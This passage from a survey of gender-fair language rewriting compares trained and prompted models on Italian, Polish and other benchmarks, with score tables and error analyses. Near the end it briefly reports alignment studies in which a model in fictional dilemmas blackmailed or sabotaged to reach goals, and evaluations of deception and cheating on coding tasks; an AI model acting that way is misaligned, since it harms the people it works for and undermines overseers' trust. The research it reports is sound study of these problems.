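| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 29.9% | 32.4% | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 23.4% | 25.6% | 97.0 |
| Minerva | 7 billion | 21.8% | 22.8% | 88.3 |

GPT-4.1 performed far better than the other models. With the short English instruction, it neutralised 89 percent of the sentences with a BERTScore of 93.2, almost exactly the human average. The judge is also an OpenAI model, which might have helped GPT-4.1 slightly, but hardly enough to explain a lead of more than 30 points over the best open model. Overall, the short instruction worked as well as the long one, and neither instruction language had a consistent advantage.

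The smaller Qwen3 models have the highest BERTScores because they changed so little, so a high BERTScore means little without a high neutrality score.

Inclusively's 38.8 percent on mGeNTE is well below the 73 percent its developers reported, but the two figures come from different kinds of sentences. Inclusively was trained on administrative documents, where the gendered word is often a noun like "students" or "professors". The mGeNTE sentences include *Spero di essere stato chiaro* (I hope I have been clear), in which the only masculine words are the participle and adjective that describe the speaker. Even so, only three of the ten open chat models had a higher average, and all three are many times Inclusively's size. Its specialised training evidently helped, even on unfamiliar text.

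### More training data or cleaner data

Piergentili and colleagues also trained six of the open models, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, to rewrite. They used LoRA at rank 32 and 162,778 sentence pairs that they had largely generated with language models in earlier work. The pairs were meant for training a classifier to label sentences as neutral or not. For training a rewriter, the two sentences in a pair should also have the same meaning, but in many pairs the meanings differed.

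They therefore trained each model twice, once on the full set and once on the cleaner half, the 81,389 pairs with the highest BERTScores.

Training on the full set produced the largest gains in neutrality. Four of the six models beat Llama 3.3's best result, though Llama 3.3 is five to nine times their size. But their BERTScores fell sharply because the models now added unrelated content. Before training, they had mostly failed by leaving gendered words in place.

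The cleaner half kept BERTScore within the human range and was the only set that improved any model on both measures. The gains in neutrality were much smaller, and LLaMAntino and Phi 4 became less neutral than with prompting alone.

Piergentili and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Pairs with very high BERTScores differ little, so a model trained on them learns to change little. The scores support this explanation, since the cut-off for the cleaner half was 94.4, while professional rewrites of the test sentences averaged 93.3. A filter that strict probably removes many good rewrites along with the bad ones.

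They also suspected that the models had learned to score well on BERTScore in particular, so they checked the outputs with a second similarity measure, BARTScore. After training on the full set, the two measures ranked outputs in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91). After training on the cleaner half, the correlation fell to 0.68. The drop fits their suspicion, but it could also have happened because the scores were now so close together that small differences changed the order.

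They also did not train on a random half of the data for comparison, so the gain may be smaller partly because there were fewer examples. They call for new high-quality data to bring open models up to the level of GPT-4.1.

### Rewriting with the schwa

Neutral Italian uses ordinary words, but non-binary Italian can also use new endings, which are much rarer in a model's training data. *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations* (Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño, 2025) compares fine-tuned and prompted models on the schwa, which turns *i cittadini devono essere tutelati* (citizens must be protected) into *ə cittadinə devono essere tutelatə*.

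The schwa had no agreed grammar, so the researchers first wrote guidelines for it. One researcher then rewrote 2,278 Italian sentences by hand, all translations of English sentences that don't specify gender. The test consisted of 841 other sentences.

The main score is coverage multiplied by accuracy. Coverage is the share of the words about people that appear in the output in any form, gendered or not. Accuracy is the share of those covered words that have the correct schwa form. The best model had a coverage of 84.15 percent and an accuracy of 79.58 percent, for a score of 66.96 percent.

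| Model | Parameters | Prompted without examples | Prompted with examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT5-base | 220 million | – | 0.32% | 66.96% |
| BLOOM | 560 million | – | – | 47.56% |
| BLOOMZ | 560 million | 0.00% | 0.00% | 47.20% |
| mT0-base | 580 million | – | 0.00% | 21.82% |
| Ministral | 8 billion | 16.74% | 30.82% | – |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 8.81% | 23.60% | – |

The best trained model, IT5, scored more than twice as high as the best prompted model, although it had less than a thirtieth as many parameters. IT5 was trained only on Italian text, which may have helped it beat larger multilingual models.

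A second measure, misgeneration, counts misplaced schwas relative to the number of words that should have one. It was 16.14 for the trained IT5 and 25.45 for Ministral, even though Ministral's prompt contained 32 examples. When prompted, BLOOMZ misplaced almost no schwas, but only because it wrote almost none.

The comparison favours training less clearly than the table suggests. Mainardi and colleagues lacked the computing power to train the two chat models, and they didn't prompt a large commercial model. Their result shows that a small trained model beats a prompted 8-billion-parameter model. In the test of neutral Italian, GPT-4.1 did very well with eight examples and no training, so a strong general model might also handle the schwa with a good prompt. For anyone limited to small models, training is the better choice, and about 2,000 examples make a large difference.

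### Typical errors

Missed forms are the most common failure of prompted open models, and trained rewriters miss some too. In a text about training for foresters, the rewriter by Amrhein and colleagues changed *Interessenten* (interested people) to *Interessent\*innen* but left *Kandidaten* (candidates) unchanged two sentences earlier. Sometimes a rewriter changes only part of a phrase. The rewritten card game rules contained *der nächste Spieler\*innen*, which joins a masculine singular article to a plural noun. One of the Italian models wrote *lə miə amicə tedesca* (my German friend), ending three words in a schwa but leaving *tedesca* feminine.

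Models also make the opposite mistake and edit words that need no change. *Atleta* (athlete) already has one form for all genders in the singular, but some of the schwa models wrote *atletə* anyway. Other models damaged words unrelated to gender. The French T5 model, for example, wrote *main-d'uvre* for *main-d'œuvre* (labour). *GATE X-E* (2024), which covers English translations, found that most errors by the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo were either unrelated changes or wrong answers that a sentence needed no rewriting.

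A general model can even add gender when it rewrites a text. In *ProText* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash restyled English texts, for example to make them more humorous. They sometimes inserted "he" or "she" where the original had no gendered pronoun, and they used "he" more often than "she" when the noun gave no clue. The prompts didn't ask for gender-fair language, so the result is weak evidence about gender-fair rewriters. But it suggests that the gender-fair step should come last, after any model that shortens a text or changes its tone.

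Changed meaning is probably the most harmful error, because a reader who has only the new text can't detect it. For example, Claude turned a debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt to *le négoce* (trade). Some loss of meaning comes from the method itself. In the omission example from the Italian guidelines, "the professor can prepare the lesson" becomes "it is possible to prepare the lesson", which leaves out who can prepare it. Greco and colleagues nevertheless consider the meaning unchanged.

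Rewriters also neutralise words for people whose gender is known. A news report in the German test mentions a 23-year-old *Besucherin* (female visitor), and the rewriter changed the word to *Besucher\*in*. The human version makes the same change, and Amrhein and colleagues don't regard it as a mistake. They argue that the gender in the input may itself be wrong, for instance because a translation program guessed it. The Polish training set follows the opposite rule and keeps the masculine *laureat* for the pianist Emanuel Ax. The same edit would therefore count as correct in one test and as an error in the other.

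### What the text alone does not show

Whether a gendered form is right often depends on facts outside the text. Mainardi and colleagues give the example of an Italian sentence about someone's second career as a *scrittrice* (female writer). The sentence was translated from English, and the original has only "a second career as a writer", so the translator added the gender. A rewriter that receives only the Italian can't distinguish this case from one in which the author knew the writer was a woman and meant to say so.

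The same thing happens with chatbots. Suppose a user asks for an Italian notice to the members of a women's football team, and the model writes *i giocatori* (the players, masculine). The correct form is the feminine *le giocatrici*, but a rewriter that doesn't have the request would probably produce a neutral or paired form, which follows its gender-fair rules but is wrong for this team. *Spero di essere stato chiaro* (I hope I was clear) has a similar problem, since the masculine is correct if the speaker is a man, and the sentence doesn't identify the speaker.

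The request may also make the genre clear, which matters because the Polish guidelines allow gender stars in press articles but not in speeches. A single paragraph doesn't always show which of the two it comes from, and many rewriters work with even less text. Inclusively splits a document into sentences and handles each one separately, so it can't use a name in one sentence to decide how to rewrite a job title in the next.

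The Italian scores don't measure how often this goes wrong, because Piergentili and colleagues tested only sentences in which the gender marking is unnecessary. A model that neutralised everybody would get a perfect score for neutrality. In the schwa training data, every gender mark in a sentence has to be removed, so there are no examples of changing one person's gender marking and keeping another's.

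When a chat model rewrites an answer, developers could also give it the user's request, or the source text if it is rewriting a translation. None of these studies tried this. A model trained to write gender-fairly already has the request when it writes, which is an advantage in principle. But the Polish proofreading examples don't teach a model to use the request, because they too contain only a general instruction and a finished text.

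## Which did better when trained and prompted models took the same test?

Trained models did far better at proofreading Polish, while a prompted model produced the best translations between Polish and English. Wróblewska and Żuk tested their seven models on IPIS before and after training, and the 2025 Polish competition then opened the same two tasks to other researchers.

In the proofreading task every model rewrites a finished text, so the results show whether training or prompting makes a better rewriter.

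### How the proofreading score works

Wróblewska and Żuk list eight acceptable versions of the sentence about the Oscar winners. All of them end with *na czerwonym dywanie* (on the red carpet), and three of them begin like this:

- Tegoroczni laureaci i tegoroczne laureatki Oscarów pozowali i pozowały
- Tegoroczne laureatki/Tegoroczni laureaci Oscarów pozowały/pozowali
- Tegoroczn\*i/e laurea\*ci/tki Oscarów pozowa\*li/ły

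The scoring program expands shortened forms, drops punctuation and conjunctions, puts everything in lower case, and ignores word order. All eight versions then consist of the same ten words: *tegoroczni, tegoroczne, laureaci, laureatki, oscarów, pozowali, pozowały, na, czerwonym, dywanie*.

The original masculine sentence has seven of these words and lacks the feminine forms *tegoroczne*, *laureatki* and *pozowały*. A model that adds only *laureatki* makes one of the three needed edits and no wrong ones. Its precision is 100 percent, its recall 33 percent and its F1 50 percent.

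The program can match different ways of naming both genders, but it can't match a paired form with a neutral one. In an official document, the guidelines allow both *uczestni\*cy/czki spotkania* and *osoby uczestniczące w spotkaniu* for participants in a meeting. If the annotators chose the first, a model that writes the second loses points for a correct answer. IPIS has at most two gender-fair versions of each passage, so this must happen sometimes. It probably hurts prompted models more, because tuned models were trained on thousands of IPIS examples that show what the annotators prefer.

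### Proofreading before and after training

Bielik-11B had the highest score of the seven models after training. The table shows how it did with and without the system prompt that sets out the rules for gender-fair Polish.

| Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, request only | 0.32% | 0.59% | 0.42% | 39.12 |
| Untuned, solved examples | 1.09% | 4.57% | 1.76% | 52.91 |
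| Untuned, English system prompt | 1.60% | 13.62% | 2.86% | 55.79 |
| Tuned, request only | 63.93% | 56.26% | 59.85% | 95.22 |
| Tuned, English system prompt | 52.30% | 51.59% | 51.94% | 94.82 |
| Tuned, Polish system prompt | 29.24% | 50.32% | 36.99% | 91.82 |

The best F1 in the table comes from these two numbers:

F1 = 2 × 63.93 × 56.26 / (63.93 + 56.26) = 59.85

The tuned model has a recall of 56.26% and a precision of 63.93%. Dividing recall by precision gives 0.88, the number of edits it makes for each edit the text needs. In a text that needs 100 edits, it makes about 88, of which 56 are right and 32 are wrong. It also misses 44 needed edits, so a person would still have to check the text.

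The untuned model with the English system prompt makes about 850 edits in the same text, and 14 of them are right. The prompt forbids paraphrasing, but a BLEU score of 56 suggests that the model rewrites much of the text anyway, so it fails partly because it changes words it should have left alone.

The 2.86 percent score is a fairer measure of what prompting can do than the untuned score of 0.42 percent, because many of the requests don't mention gender and the system prompt explains the rules. None of the other untuned models did much better, with or without solved examples.

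| Model | Best untuned F1 | Tuned F1, no system prompt | Tuned F1, better system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.46% | 43.29% | 35.09% |
| Llama-8B | 0.94% | 48.04% | 43.85% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.95% | 52.66% | 47.88% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 0.60% | 53.04% | 47.79% |
| Bielik-7B | 0.57% | 53.49% | 49.49% |
| PLLuM-12B | 3.64% | 58.62% | 55.80% |
| Bielik-11B | 2.86% | 59.85% | 51.94% |

Earlier training on Polish text seems to help, but mainly after a model has also been tuned on gender-fair examples. After tuning, PLLuM-12B scored six points higher than Mistral-Nemo, its multilingual relative, and Llama-PLLuM-8B scored five points higher than Llama-8B. Before tuning, all four scored close to zero, which Wróblewska and Żuk expected because the Polish text used to train the specialised models is mostly standard Polish. A better command of Polish endings probably helps a model apply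 gender-fair rules once it has learned them.

Larger models also did better after tuning. The three with 11 or 12 billion parameters averaged 57.04 percent, against 49.46 percent for the four smaller ones. Most of the tuned models, though not Mistral-7B, had higher precision than recall, so they missed needed edits more often than they made wrong ones.

The system prompt lowered the score of every tuned model in both languages, although Wróblewska and Żuk report that they also trained models with the prompt. A long prompt doesn't always lead to a low score. Majczyk used the Polish prompt in both training and testing, and the model scored 60.39 percent. But Majczyk used a different model with different training settings, and didn't train a version without the prompt for comparison.

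### The proofreading competition

PolEval (2025) is a yearly competition in which researchers test software for Polish on shared data. Entrants could see their scores on one half of the test before the deadline, but the organisers hid the scores on the other half until afterwards. This stops people from adjusting a system until it happens to fit the test.

Four researchers entered the gender-fair task, and two of them took part in both proofreading and translation. Entrants could use any publicly available model but no proprietary ones. They could not put any of the IPIS training or development data into systems such as ChatGPT or Claude.

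| Proofreading entry | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majczyk, Qwen3-8B | Tuned | 64.50% | 56.77% | 60.39% | 95.76 |
| Paszkowska, plT5-base | Tuned | 53.83% | 5.49% | 9.96% | 69.09 |
| Wróbel, Bielik-11B v2.6 | Prompted | 8.43% | 7.51% | 7.94% | 88.34 |

Krzysztof Wróbel's entry is the best test of careful prompting. Wróblewska writes that the prompt contained solved examples and specified a fixed data format for the answer. The model first identified the terms that needed changing and then generated the new text.

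This largely stopped the excessive rewriting. Wróbel's system had a BLEU score of 88, compared with 56 for the untuned Bielik-11B with a system prompt. Wróbel's system made about 89 edits for every 100 the text needed, almost exactly as many as the tuned models. But fewer than 8 of those 89 edits matched the reference, compared with 56 or 57 for the tuned models.

Some of the other edits may have been acceptable neutral forms that the scoring program couldn't match. But for Wróbel's entry to reach the tuned models' recall, about 60 percent of its "wrong" edits would have to be correct. The scoring may exaggerate the gap between tuning and prompting, but it's unlikely to explain all of it.

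Tuning didn't guarantee a good result either. In *Instruction fine-tuning using pragmatic layer*, Paszkowska (2025) trained plT5-base, which is much smaller than the other models at about 280 million parameters, with instructions to look for clues about people's gender. The model should change *Pani Anna jest lekarzem* (Ms Anna is a doctor) to *Pani Anna jest lekarką*, with the feminine noun, but keep the same sentence about *Pan Kowalski* (Mr Kowalski) masculine.

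The edits that the model made were right more than half the time, but it made very few. (Paszkowska's paper prints a recall of 15.49 percent, which doesn't fit its F1 of 9.96 percent. Wróblewska's figure of 5.49 does.)

The low recall has several possible causes besides the model's size. Paszkowska attributes it to a cautious rule to use *osoba* or another neutral form when the model found no clue about gender, and suggests using paired forms instead. The settings also limited sequences to 256 tokens, and the instruction and its eight examples alone are longer than that. If the limit applied to the whole input, part of the instruction or the text never reached the model. The model also returned nothing for several passages.

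### Did the smaller tuned model beat the larger one?

Majczyk's Qwen3-8B set a new record of 60.39 percent, just above the 59.85 percent of the tuned Bielik-11B. Qwen3-8B is smaller and has no special training in Polish, so if the difference is real, it would suggest that the choice of training settings matters more than model size or extra Polish text.

However, the two scores almost certainly come from different sets of passages. Majczyk's is from the hidden half of the test, which has 2,639 passages. Majczyk's paper labels the Bielik score as a result for the hidden half too, but the score, precision and recall are all identical to those Wróblewska and Żuk had already published for all 5,278 passages. That would be very unlikely if Bielik had been scored on only half of them.

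The gap of 0.54 points is also smaller than the variation between runs of Majczyk's model, so the sensible reading is a tie. Over three runs on the same passages, the model averaged 61.31 percent with a standard deviation of 0.94. Only about 74 percent of the passages came out identical in all three runs.

Majczyk's later average of 62.8 percent, at LoRA rank 32, is three points above Bielik's, a gap too large to be variation between runs. But that rank was the best of five tried on the same test passages, and nobody has published the tuned Bielik's score on those passages alone. The results do show that an 8-billion-parameter model can do about as well as an 11-billion-parameter one. Majczyk trained the smaller model on consumer graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory.

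### What the translation score measures

The organisers ranked translation entries by chrF. As Czajka explains, they computed it directly on the output, without first expanding the gender-fair forms. A model that writes *pracownicy i pracownice* (workers) therefore loses points if the reference has "pracownic\*y/e", although both forms refer to the same people.

The score also depends mostly on words that have nothing to do with gender. Wróblewska prints one test-style item, Article 28 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives workers and employers the right to bargain collectively. The Polish reference has 52 words, only two of which are gender-fair forms, "pracownic\*y/e" (workers) and "pracodaw\*cy/czynie" (employers). A translation that differed only in using the generic masculines *pracownicy* and *pracodawcy* would match the other 50 words and score very well.

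In the Polish-to-English direction, the output is ordinary English. A good score there shows that a model can read gender-fair Polish without copying its paired forms into English, but not that it can write gender-fair Polish. The translation results therefore mainly measure translation quality and are weaker evidence about gender-fair language than the proofreading results.

### Translation before and after training

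Wróblewska and Żuk trained separate versions of their models for translation on only the 1,728 translation items. The table gives chrF scores without a system prompt, averaged over requests in Polish and in English.

| Model | Polish to English, untuned | Polish to English, tuned | English to Polish, untuned | English to Polish, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68.9 | 42.1 | 47.3 | 58.6 |
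| Llama-8B | 49.5 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 75.6 | 44.5 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 68.6 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| Bielik-7B | 63.9 | 71.8 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| PLLuM-12B | 71.2 | 76.3 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Bielik-11B | 72.9 | 76.9 | 68.5 | 55.5 |

In Polish-to-English translation, tuning improved five models but made the two multilingual Mistral models much worse. With requests in Polish, Mistral-Nemo's BLEU score fell from 53.68 to 10.75. Wróblewska and Żuk give no examples of these translations, so it isn't clear whether the model translated badly, answered in the wrong language or kept generating text after it had finished the translation.

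Prompting was clearly better than tuning for Bielik-11B's translations from English to Polish, where tuning lowered its score by 13 points. With solved examples and the English system prompt, the untuned model produced the best Polish translations of all the models, with a chrF of 72.8 for requests in English.

Prompting had an even larger advantage in the competition. The baseline in this table is the best result from Wróblewska and Żuk's untuned models in each direction, and the scores are again averages over both request languages.

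| Translation entry | Method | Polish to English, chrF | English to Polish, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wróbel, Bielik-11B v2.6 | Prompted | 88.2 | 79.9 |
| Baseline (Mistral-Nemo, Bielik-11B) | Prompted | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| Majczyk, Qwen3-8B | Tuned | 63.9 | 53.8 |
| Czajka, Bielik-7B | Tuned | 46.3 | 30.7 |

The baseline and the entries probably weren't tested on exactly the same passages here either. The original study had 456 test items and 304 development items, and the competition had 760 test items, the sum of the two. But a different selection of passages is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

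### Why tuning failed at translation

Wróblewska and Żuk blame the small training set. There were nearly fourteen times as many proofreading items as translation items. They suggest that with so few examples, a model may learn narrow patterns that don't apply elsewhere (overfitting), and that training may also overwrite some of its existing ability to translate. According to Wróblewska, Wróbel chose not to train a model for the same reason.

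The changes in English-to-Polish scores fit the idea that tuning overwrites existing skill. Bielik-11B had the highest score before tuning and lost the most, while Mistral-7B had the lowest and gained the most. A model that already translates well has more to lose from brief training on a few legal texts. In the Italian schwa test, about 2,300 sentences were enough to teach a small model to write with the schwa, but that model had no existing skill with it for training to damage.

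Overfitting in the usual sense is a less convincing explanation. According to *IPIS*, all the texts with an English version come from three EU legal acts: the Charter and the two main treaties. The training and test passages share their subject and style, so a model that had learned little beyond the language of EU treaties should still have done well. A shortage of data also doesn't explain why the same items ruined Mistral-Nemo's English but improved PLLuM-12B's. Testing the models after one pass through the training items instead of three would be a simple check, but the paper reports no such test.

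The two tuned competition entries scored low, but this is weaker evidence against tuning than it appears. Czajka trained Bielik-7B on the same items as Wróblewska and Żuk but scored 46.3 and 30.7, compared with their 71.8 and 63.6. Czajka limited each answer to 256 tokens, which would cut off a long treaty article, and used a much smaller LoRA scaling factor than they did. Czajka's low scores probably reflect these settings more than any general weakness of tuning.

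Majczyk's entry has no score for Qwen3-8B without tuning, and that model may have been a weaker translator than Bielik-11B from the start. Wróblewska also does not make clear whether Majczyk trained a separate model for translation or used the proofreading model for both tasks.

### Why Wróbel's prompts worked so well

One possible reason is that the examples in the prompt showed the model which notation to use. This matters for translation into Polish, where the scoring treats a paired form and a star form as different. The notation in the data varies. One item, from Article 27 of the Charter, has *pracowników i pracownic* and another form with a slash, while the item from Article 28 uses stars. A translator can't guess these choices from the English text, but good examples can show which are likely.

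The original tests give this explanation mixed support. With a request in English, solved examples raised the untuned Bielik-11B's chrF score for translation into Polish from 65.3 to 68.1, and adding the English system prompt raised it to 72.8. With a request in Polish, the examples alone lowered the score from 71.8 to 68.8.

Notation also can't explain Wróbel's lead in translating into English, since the English translations contain no gender-fair forms. Wróbel told the model to remove the feminine half of each pair when translating into English, which prevents mistakes like "attendees and attendees". This instruction affects only a few words in most passages, yet Wróbel's BLEU score was 80, compared with about 54 for the best untuned model.

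A BLEU of 80 means that the output matches the reference almost word for word, which is unusual even for excellent translations. The English references are official treaty texts available on many websites, so they were probably in Bielik's training data. A newer version of the model or a better prompt may have helped it reproduce the official wording.

Wróbel used version 2.6 of Bielik-11B, whereas Wróblewska and Żuk used version 2.3. Nobody in either round tested version 2.6 with ordinary prompts, so the effect of the newer model can't be separated from that of the prompts. The newer version alone was not enough for gender-fair writing, because it reached an F1 of only 7.94 percent in proofreading.

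### Models and methods missing from the tests

Nearly all the models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters. The competition banned proprietary models such as GPT-4.1, which did so well with a prompt alone in the Italian rewriting test. Wróbel's proofreading score therefore shows what one set of prompts achieved with an 11-billion-parameter model, not the best that prompting can do in Polish.

Wróblewska and Żuk also acknowledge that they didn't test whether tuning affects fluency, coherence or meaning, and they plan to run their models on public benchmarks. The high BLEU scores show that the models tuned for proofreading left most of each text unchanged. The losses in translation are a reason to test whether these models still answer questions, summarise or follow other instructions as well as they did before training, which BLEU doesn't measure.

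No entrant used a rewriter to revise text that an ordinary model had written freely. A direct comparison would give the same everyday requests to a tuned model and to an untuned model followed by a rewriter, and have Polish speakers judge both sets of answers. The judges could accept any correct gender-fair form, including the neutral ones that the IPIS scoring misses.

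## Does trained-in gender-fair language carry over to other tasks?

A model trained to use gender-fair language should use it even when nobody asks for it. If a school requests a job advertisement in Polish, an ordinary model might write *Szukamy doświadczonego nauczyciela* (we are looking for an experienced teacher), with a masculine noun and adjective. A gender-fair model would add *lub doświadczonej nauczycielki* (or an experienced female teacher) or choose a neutral wording. It should do the same in a summary of a news report or an email to parents.

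Wróblewska and Żuk call gender inclusivity an "inherent feature" of their trained models, which implies that the models write gender-fair text without being told to. But their tests measure only what the models do when instructed to write it.

### The requests in the Polish tests

When translating, the model has to choose the Polish forms itself, but the translation requests in IPIS, like some of the proofreading requests, can ask for inclusive text directly, for example "Translate the English text into gender-inclusive Polish".

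The wording of the test requests was probably familiar to the models too, since each of the 260 proofreading requests appears about 90 times in the training items. A model could learn from this to use gender-fair forms only when it receives such a request, or to use them everywhere. Both would produce the same output on the IPIS items, so the scores can't show which one a model has learned.

The existing models and data would allow a partial check. Researchers could ask the models tuned only on proofreading to translate an English text into Polish, without requesting gender-fair forms. If such forms appeared, the training would have carried over to a new task.

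### Proofreading is rewriting

Wróblewska and Żuk describe gender-fair rewriting as turning any text, including a biased model's output, into a gender-inclusive version with the same content. Their own proofreading task fits this description, so the models they test on it are rewriting text, even though the aim was to improve general models instead of building a new rewriter.

A developer could therefore use the tuned Bielik-11B to rewrite another model's output, even if that model is proprietary and the developer can't access its weights. The proofreading scores support rewriting after generation at least as much as they support training gender-fair language into the model.

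The tuned model could also proofread its own drafts. Based on its recall in the test, it would make about 56 of every 100 needed edits, even if the training had not made the drafts any more gender-fair. But this requires a second step, which the built-in approach was supposed to avoid. The estimate also assumes that the drafts resemble the IPIS texts, many of which are legal or parliamentary.

### The argument for carry-over

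Wróblewska and Żuk base their hope for carry-over on a finding by Wei and colleagues, which they interpret as a general improvement in following instructions. Such an improvement should help a model respond to a request for gender-fair text. But it gives no reason to expect the model's wording to change when a user asks only for a job advertisement, because that request contains no instruction about gender.

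IPIS also has little of the variety the argument depends on. Proofreading makes up 93 percent of the training items, and each tuned model was trained on only one of the two tasks.

The loss setting may even work against gender-fair defaults, because it also trains the proofreading models to predict the generic masculines in the source texts. When such a model writes freely, it could use either generic masculines or gender-fair forms.

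Some carry-over is still plausible. The LoRA matrices affect the model's output on every request, including those unrelated to proofreading. After training on thousands of examples in which a feminine form follows a masculine one, the model may produce more such pairs in its own writing, but the proofreading scores don't show how many more.

### Training a model to prefer unbiased answers

Preference training comes closer to changing a model's default behaviour. In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compiled about 8,000 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

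GPT-3.5 wrote questions based on texts that were sexist or discussed differences between women and men. It also wrote the preferred answers, while a small model without safety training wrote the rejected ones. Human evaluators found 99.7 percent of the preferred answers free of gender bias, but found bias in only 50.4 percent of the rejected answers. About half of the pairs therefore train a model to prefer a better answer but not a less biased one.

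The team trained four models on this data and compared them with two other versions of the same models, one without preference training and one trained on 45,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for making models less harmful. Human evaluators ranked the three versions' answers to 836 questions held back from GenderAlign, giving three points to the least biased answer and one to the most biased.

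The evaluation also included WinoGender, a test not used in training. It measures the correlation between a model's probability of using a female pronoun for an occupation and the real share of women in that job, where zero means no link.

| Model | Ranking score: no preference training | HH-RLHF | GenderAlign | Pronoun correlation: no preference training | HH-RLHF | GenderAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
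| Llama2-7B | 1.58 | 1.91 | 2.51 | 0.434 | 0.361 | 0.372 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.35 | 2.09 | 2.56 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.622 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.64 | 2.01 | 2.35 | 0.592 | 0.686 | 0.546 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 1.57 | 1.96 | 2.47 | 0.588 | 0.525 | 0.441 |

(The correlations are averages that ignore whether the link is positive or negative.)

Training on GenderAlign produced the least biased answers in all four cases, with far fewer examples than HH-RLHF. It carried over only partly to the unfamiliar pronoun test, where it reduced the correlation for every model by 8 to 26 percent.

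Results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, are harder to interpret because a model that guesses can look unbiased. On questions that didn't contain enough information for an answer, Llama2-7B's bias score fell from 2.2 to 0.3 after training. But the trained model answered only 31 percent of all questions correctly, slightly less than it would get by guessing among the three options.

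Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the mix of bias types in the training data matters. They trained Llama2-7B on four sets of 1,000 examples. The GenderAlign examples worked better with GenderAlign's own, more even mix (2.22 points) than with the mix in HH-RLHF (1.67). This could mean that variety helps, but the test questions also came from GenderAlign, so its mix was closer to the test.

The questions in GenderAlign don't ask for unbiased answers, so the ranking measures default behaviour. But they are still about gender, such as whether it is normal for women to cook at home, while a request for a job advertisement contains no such cue. The dataset is also in English and mainly covers opinions and stereotypes, so it provides little evidence of whether a model writing in Polish would use only *nauczyciel* or add *nauczycielka*.

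The same method could teach gender-fair defaults directly. Each example would be an everyday Polish request with two answers, identical except that the preferred one is gender-fair and the rejected one uses generic masculines. A rewriter could draft the preferred answers from a model's ordinary output, and human editors could correct them.

### How much a prompt changes a model's bias

Standing instructions in a prompt may also change a model's answers without changing the tendencies behind them. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,160 English sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and had them decide which of the two people the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

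They did this once from the models' word probabilities, without an instruction, and again with prompts. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher for all four models. If a model linked an occupation to men without a prompt, it almost always did so with a prompt too.

A high correlation means the pattern stayed the same, even if the bias shrank. With a simple prompt, the average bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 22 to 10 percent, although the correlation was 0.94.

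Prompts designed to reduce bias had very uneven effects. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with unprompted bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Added instruction against bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Statement that most people in each job have the less typical gender | 9.3% | −0.47 |

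The placeholder method worked well here, but the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher for the other three models. It also stayed high, at 0.90 or above, when the prompt included 20 to 100 solved examples, though the best set of examples roughly halved the average bias.

Sivakumar and colleagues also compared two models before and after ordinary instruction tuning. The before-and-after correlation was 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B, and average bias fell only slightly, from 41 to 34 percent for Mistral and from 31 to 29 percent for Falcon. General instruction tuning evidently leaves most of a model's gender associations in place. Tuning on thousands of examples chosen to change how a model writes about people could still have a larger effect.

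These experiments measure which jobs a model associates with men or women, and wording may be easier to control than those associations. GPT-4.1's success at neutralising Italian sentences suggests that a model can follow a rule about word forms when asked, whatever its associations. The persistence of those associations matters more for how a model behaves by default, without such a rule.

### Broad and narrow carry-over in alignment training

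Alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend, varies greatly in how far it carries over to other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal through blackmail or sabotage. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own dilemmas, worked at least as well and led to better results in a broader audit. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's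 character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on a small amount of data carried over broadly to other tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5 percent of a model's training data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. On 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. A model trained with conversations from many fields improved on 44 of 53 evaluations and became significantly worse on three.

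Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from its fine-tuning examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents that describe different principles. A Polish model that first trained on explanations of why and when to name both genders might therefore learn from the IPIS examples to use gender-fair language in its writing generally, while a model without that earlier training might learn only how to proofread.

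It's uncertain how much of this applies to gender-fair language, because honesty affects almost everything a model does, while gender-fair Polish is a set of rules about nouns, verbs and endings. Still, the alignment results suggest that training on more proofreading items would be a poor way to change a model's defaults, and that developers should try explanations and a wider range of tasks.

### A test that would settle the question

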